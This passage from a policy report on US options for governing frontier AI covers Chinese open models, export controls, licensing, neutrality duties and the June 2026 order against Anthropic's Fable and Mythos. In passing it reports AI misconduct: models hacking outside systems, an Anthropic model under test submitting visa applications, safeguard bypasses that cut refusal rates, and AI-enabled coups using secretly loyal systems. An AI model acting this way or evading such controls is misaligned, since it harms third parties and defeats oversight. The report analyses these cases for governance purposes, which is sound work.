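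The security evidence supports some restrictions better than others. Testers reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Hackers who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Both findings are reasons to strengthen defences, but Airbnb would not fix either problem by giving up Qwen. Researchers found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. That puts users at risk and is a good reason to keep such models away from power stations and weapons.

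The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where a model comes from, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
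- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Bot Mutiny adds that agencies could grant narrow waivers. None of these amounts to a ban on ordinary business use. Other officials had considered going further. In July, the White House and Congress were discussing proposals to ban or severely limit models such as K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026).

### How far a ban could reach

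The government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. In 2020, a federal court rejected Huawei's challenge to a similar purchasing ban, so the committees' rule for contractors would probably survive a legal challenge.

A ban on private use would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to class as speech because people can't read them, but Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections. Under the Supreme Court's rules for film censorship, for example, the censor had to decide quickly and then justify any refusal to a judge.

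Supporters of a ban can cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The Court relied on the danger that TikTok would pass Americans' personal data to China. A model on an American company's own server doesn't do that, so the government would need different evidence. A ban on commercial hosting would be easier to defend than a ban on downloading, since it regulates a business and leaves researchers free to study the weights.

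Export controls can't replace keeping the leading developers at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they work only at the right chokepoints. American law gives the government different powers at each chokepoint.

| What the government wants to control | Reach of US export controls |
|---|---|
| Chips for training and running models | Strong, apart from smuggling |
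| Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Licence needed above a threshold since November 2026 |
| Foreigners' use of an American closed model | Tried in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis |
| Unpublished American weights | Commerce removed its special category for these in November 2026, but can still send a company an individual order |
| Published American weights | Almost none, because the rules exempt published technology |
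| Chinese weights that Americans download | None, because nothing leaves the United States |

Chips remain a useful chokepoint even after an open model is published, because a company needs many chips to serve a model like Kimi K3 to millions of people.

### Where the two aims collide

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how a measure to protect the US lead in AI can damage an American developer. The Commerce Department told the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere.

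Lawfare reported that within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as access without borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Neither could have trained a model that quickly in response to the order. But foreign customers had just learned that Washington could cut off an American service overnight, whereas a copy of GLM-5.2 would keep working.

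Limits on American open weights would probably drive users away more directly. Brookings warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. When Meta's models fell behind in 2025, developers on OpenRouter switched to Chinese ones within months. They would have the same reason to switch if a rule delayed or weakened American releases. An essay in Just Security recommends deciding how to release each model based on that model's risks, since published information would leak to particular countries despite attempts to keep it from them.

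Limits on Chinese models conflict with the spread of open models in another way. A general ban in November would have removed the six models ahead of the best American one when no replacement existed. Amazon published Ergo about two weeks later, which made such a ban much less disruptive, though nobody had planned the timing.

### What to do first

Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the American frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, protecting the lead in closed models more tightly would not solve the problem, and the United States should start by supplying open models. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute also wants to strengthen supply, by pairing American open models with free software for running them efficiently, because China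 is building a similar package around Huawei's chips. He accepts targeted controls at the frontier but warns that overbroad ones push foreign developers towards Chinese models and hardware.

The argument for restricting Chinese models before competitive American ones exist is that American developers can't compete while state support holds Chinese prices down, so a ban would create the market they need, and that dependence on Chinese models grows with every month of delay. But a ban would raise users' costs immediately, while a competitive new model takes months to build and might not come. The companies that benefited from the ban would also have less reason to keep their prices low.

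The DoorDash evidence suggests a compromise. Federal agencies could immediately stop using Chinese models in sensitive work, since Ergo and other models can already do much of it. Requiring companies to disclose which models their products contain would cost little and would help buyers whatever Congress decided later. Operators of critical infrastructure could get at least six months' notice, the time DoorDash would need in its hardest case. The notice period would start only once an American open model had passed suitable tests. Other businesses could keep choosing for themselves.

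Chip controls may change this tradeoff before Congress does. If the best Chinese models fell nine months behind the frontier, as DeepSeek's researchers feared, an American open model with Ergo's lag of about six months would be three months ahead of them. American users would then lose very little if Chinese models were restricted, but the best open model would be further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro was in December 2026.

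## Ownership and control of the frontier companies

Protecting its leading developers also makes the United States depend on their executives' decisions. While the companies are privately owned, a few people choose which abilities to develop, how much testing is enough and who gets a new model first. State ownership would give those choices to officials who already command the police and the army.

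### Two fears about concentrated power

Three companies sell most of the access to frontier models. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, a paper for Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures of business spending on model APIs in 2025. Anthropic received 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results:

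40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834

US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. OpenAI had half of the market at the end of 2023 but has since lost the lead. Even so, Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the months until the next one overtakes it.

Executives also decide how much risk to impose on people who have never been customers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The owners of the hacked systems knew nothing of those warnings and had no say in the decision. OpenAI itself argued in a June 2026 blueprint for federal rules that such choices should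 be made through democratic processes, and that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

The opposite fear is that a government with its own frontier AI would need fewer people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak information or stall, but a leader could manage without these people if AI systems did their jobs. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power with AI systems that were openly or secretly loyal to it, especially if nobody else had comparable systems. A company's chief executive could try this too, but a president starts with legal command of the armed forces.

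### Whether open models disperse power

In an essay of 28 July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios's summary. But using a model does not give people control over it. People who use Meta's assistant depend on Meta, which was keeping its best models closed when he wrote.

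Open weights give users control of their own copy, which limits how badly a closed developer can treat its customers. Anysphere, for example, built its main coding model on an open model from Moonshot, so it can keep selling a product even if Anthropic or OpenAI cuts it off.

The effect on the frontier itself is much weaker. Suppose the length of task that the leading model can complete doubles every D months, and open models trail by L months. The leader can then complete tasks longer than the best open model can by a factor of

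2^(L / D)

A three-month lag that looks harmless in 2026 could become a decisive advantage for the leader if AI sped up AI research. At the 5.5-month doubling time Mozilla calculated for closed models, that lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.5. If ability doubled every month, the same lag would put it ahead by a factor of 8. A developer that used its best model internally for another three months before selling it would be ahead by a factor of 64.

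How much someone can use an open model also depends on how many chips they have. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so it could run roughly 10,000 times as many copies of an open model as a university with 100 H100s. Downloading an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't give anyone a say in what Anthropic trains next.

Open models that trail the frontier therefore disperse power over prices and everyday uses, but leave power over the frontier mostly with the companies that already hold it. They would still help somewhat in Forethought's scenario, because a court, newspaper or opposition party with six-month-old AI could detect and resist more than one with no AI.

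### Voluntary commitments

The weakest form of control is a promise. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that each company should set up:

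1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published some on 3 December.

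| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over safety | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors, if possible | End of January 2027 |

The design resembles financial auditing, with the important difference that nobody inspects the AI auditors. Since 2002, American law has made a listed company's auditor answer to independent directors and has put auditors under a public inspector. The AI companies choose their own auditors, the audits have no deadline, and none of the five promises includes publishing the findings.

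Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that broke a public promise might still be liable for deceiving customers or investors. But a plaintiff would need to show a definite breach, which would be very hard because each company writes its own minimum standards.

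The accord also has gaps in its membership. Amazon, which published the open model Ergo in early December, did not sign it.

Threats can make a voluntary scheme more effective. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), executives thought it would be risky to skip the government's voluntary pre-release review. In October the task force that oversees the accord told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A State Department spokesman told Gold (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026) that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

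Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei is closer to the truth, but the promised teams and board reports will at least create records that a court or regulator could later demand.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to release a model. Congress had three main proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

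| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

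Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. They wanted instead to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

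A rule about release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three because its evaluators inside the company could see such a model. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and at that pace it would release about six more updates before they took effect.

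Courts may impose some liability sooner. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a state law on computer access and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence.

Licensing can fail through regulatory capture, as Sacks fears, or through political misuse. A Commerce Department regulator would answer to the president, who could use licensing to punish a company he disliked. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder.

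The bills may not pass. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Republicans do want rules, however. In November, Celeste Maloy of Utah joined two Democrats in releasing the outline of a safety bill, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called sweeping and bipartisan.

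### Duties to serve customers on equal terms

Ramzanali and Rajan want a narrower duty, modelled on the rules that stop telephone companies from favouring some callers over others. A developer that sells access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, access or quality, and its own products would count as customers.

Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some users left for competing tools, although Windsurf still offered other companies' models. Anthropic stood to gain because it sold its own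 coding tool. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's leaders and technology rights, and the startup Cognition bought the rest.

The sample law in *AI Neutrality* would also forbid developers to:

- charge customers for switching to another model or using several;
- give their own affiliates priority when computing is scarce;
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it.

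Developers would have to publish their prices and their reasons for refusing service. They could still turn away sanctioned companies, companies controlled by foreign adversaries, and fraudsters. Ramzanali and Rajan think Congress should pass the rule, because the Federal Trade Commission would face a lawsuit if it issued the rule, antitrust cases address one company at a time, and companies have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

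Enforcement would depend heavily on how "similar" is interpreted. Anthropic could argue that a startup about to join OpenAI is in a different position from an independent one. Anthropic would also worry about distillation. The sample law lets a developer protect itself against deceptive or illegal activity, but a rival that pays for access under its own name and distills the model might not be doing anything deceptive or illegal. Early access for selected cyber defenders would need a clear exception. Slower service is hard to prove unless an inspector can send identical requests from favoured and ordinary accounts and compare the results.

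Neutrality would protect startups from one real abuse. It would have no effect on which models a company trains or how dangerous they are.

### Government shareholdings

A government can also gain influence over a company by taking shares in it. In August 2025, the United States turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent, without a seat on the board. The stake gives the government a share of Intel's value but little control. Two months earlier, it had taken a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries little financial value but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

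No such stake exists in a leading American AI developer. South Korea plans to take one in its frontier project. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes full public ownership after a crash.

An ordinary 10 percent stake in Anthropic would cost the government $175 billion at the company's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion. That is 35 times what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. The founders could still outvote the government on ordinary shareholder matters.

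A stake would also give the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. If a safety order cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, a 10 percent government stake would lose $8.75 billion. Officials might hesitate to issue the order, or act more readily against a competitor in which the government had no stake. A golden share avoids most of this conflict and costs far less. But a president could use the veto for political ends unless the terms listed exactly which decisions it covered, such as selling the company abroad or moving weights out of the country.

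### A single national project

The most far-reaching option is a single project that the government funds and directs. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all mental work. The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before any others.

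Despite the name, this plan looks more like a huge purchasing programme than nationalisation. The companies would do much of the work, and the commission did not settle who would own the resulting model.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a rival would intervene. The United States could dominate China if it succeeded, and everyone could die if it lost control of the system. China would have reason to prevent either outcome, first by spying, then by sabotaging training runs through cyberattacks, and finally by attacking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An openly declared race for dominance would make such attacks more likely.

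Their argument applies to private companies too. China would have as much to fear from a superintelligence owned by OpenAI as from one built by a national project, especially if Washington could take it over. A national project adds a declared state purpose, which makes it harder for Beijing to treat the work as ordinary business. Deterrence also requires each side to see how close the other is to superintelligence. Satellite images helped Epoch AI estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site, but they cannot show what the chips inside are training.

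Forethought compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It considered three effects of merging them.

A merger would end the race between American companies, which might leave more time for safety work. But it could also alarm China into racing harder, so Forethought was unsure about the overall effect.

The effect on security was also unclear. Suppose each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to foreign spies. The chance that at least one company does is

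1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent

A single project would be safer if its chance of theft stayed below 34 percent. It would be better guarded, but foreign spies would focus on it. A government could also demand tighter security from all four companies without merging them.

Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the companies into one project would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would put the best AI under one chain of command, where a few people could use it before anyone else knew what it could do. Separate companies compete for customers and can expose one another's misconduct, and each can refuse a government's demand while others remain in business.

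Cost is a further obstacle to a secret government project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about 20 times that adjusted figure on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone. If there were a secret project, open models could match everything on public sale and still be years behind the government's own.

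### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Such a designation lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its systems, including those that contractors build.

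Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

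The majority's reasoning could apply to any closed developer, because OpenAI and Google can change their models too. If the Pentagon had a model's weights on its own machines, no supplier could alter or withdraw the model during an operation. The Pentagon could get such weights by using an open model or through a private contract with a closed developer.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue in late 2026, and the designation did not prevent a record share offering. A smaller company that depended on defence work would probably have given in.

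When an AI company limits the government's use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, some people will see it as defending Americans' rights, and others as a contractor overruling an elected government. Both views are uncomfortable because Congress could write rules on these uses itself. Without such rules, the limits depend on how much business a supplier can afford to lose.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

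The government used a much faster tool in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company was ordered to deny all foreign nationals access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department issued it using export-control powers.

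The order covered only foreigners, though people often call it a ban on the models. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it turned the models off for everyone itself. It had already resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code that exploited a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

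| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic turns both off |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order ended through negotiation, without a judge ruling on it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests and part of its computing capacity. Bove thought the planned share offering gave the company another reason to cooperate, since few investors would welcome a business that officials could shut down at will.

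The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order showed that the executive branch can take a product off the market in an evening, faster than a company can get to court. But the executive branch has no comparable routine control over what the company trains or how it tests the result. In less than four months, the same administration went from an emergency order to an accord under which companies police themselves.

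Anthropic objected to the order but supported letting the government block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would have required the Commerce Department to present its evidence, but might have let the department keep Fable off the market for longer.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public see its finances regularly and made its executives legally answerable for misleading investors. Basu reported that the company warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Duball noted that it also warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over autonomous systems.

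These warnings also protect the company, because investors can hardly complain later about a risk it disclosed before they bought. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to an investor, so a dangerous test result that costs the company nothing might never appear in its accounts.

A stock market listing lets ordinary savers and pension funds own part of the company, but gives them little control. Even if every outside shareholder wanted a model withheld, or released sooner, the founders would win an ordinary vote with their 50.1 percent. That protects the founders from impatient investors and makes them harder to replace if their judgment is poor.

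Shareholders can apply pressure without votes. If the share price falls, raising new capital becomes more expensive and employees' shares lose value, so staff may leave for a competitor. Investors can immediately see the cost of an extra month of safety testing, but quarterly reports don't show the accident it might prevent.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits and could defend a costly delay in court. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose. In Delaware, where most such companies register, shareholders of a listed company need 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily meet this threshold, but a hospital hacked by one of Anthropic's models could not sue to enforce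 the public purpose unless it first bought enough shares.

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI's large losses were another reason to wait. Staying private does not remove the pressure for an early release, because private investors can press for one too, and private companies disclose far less to the public.
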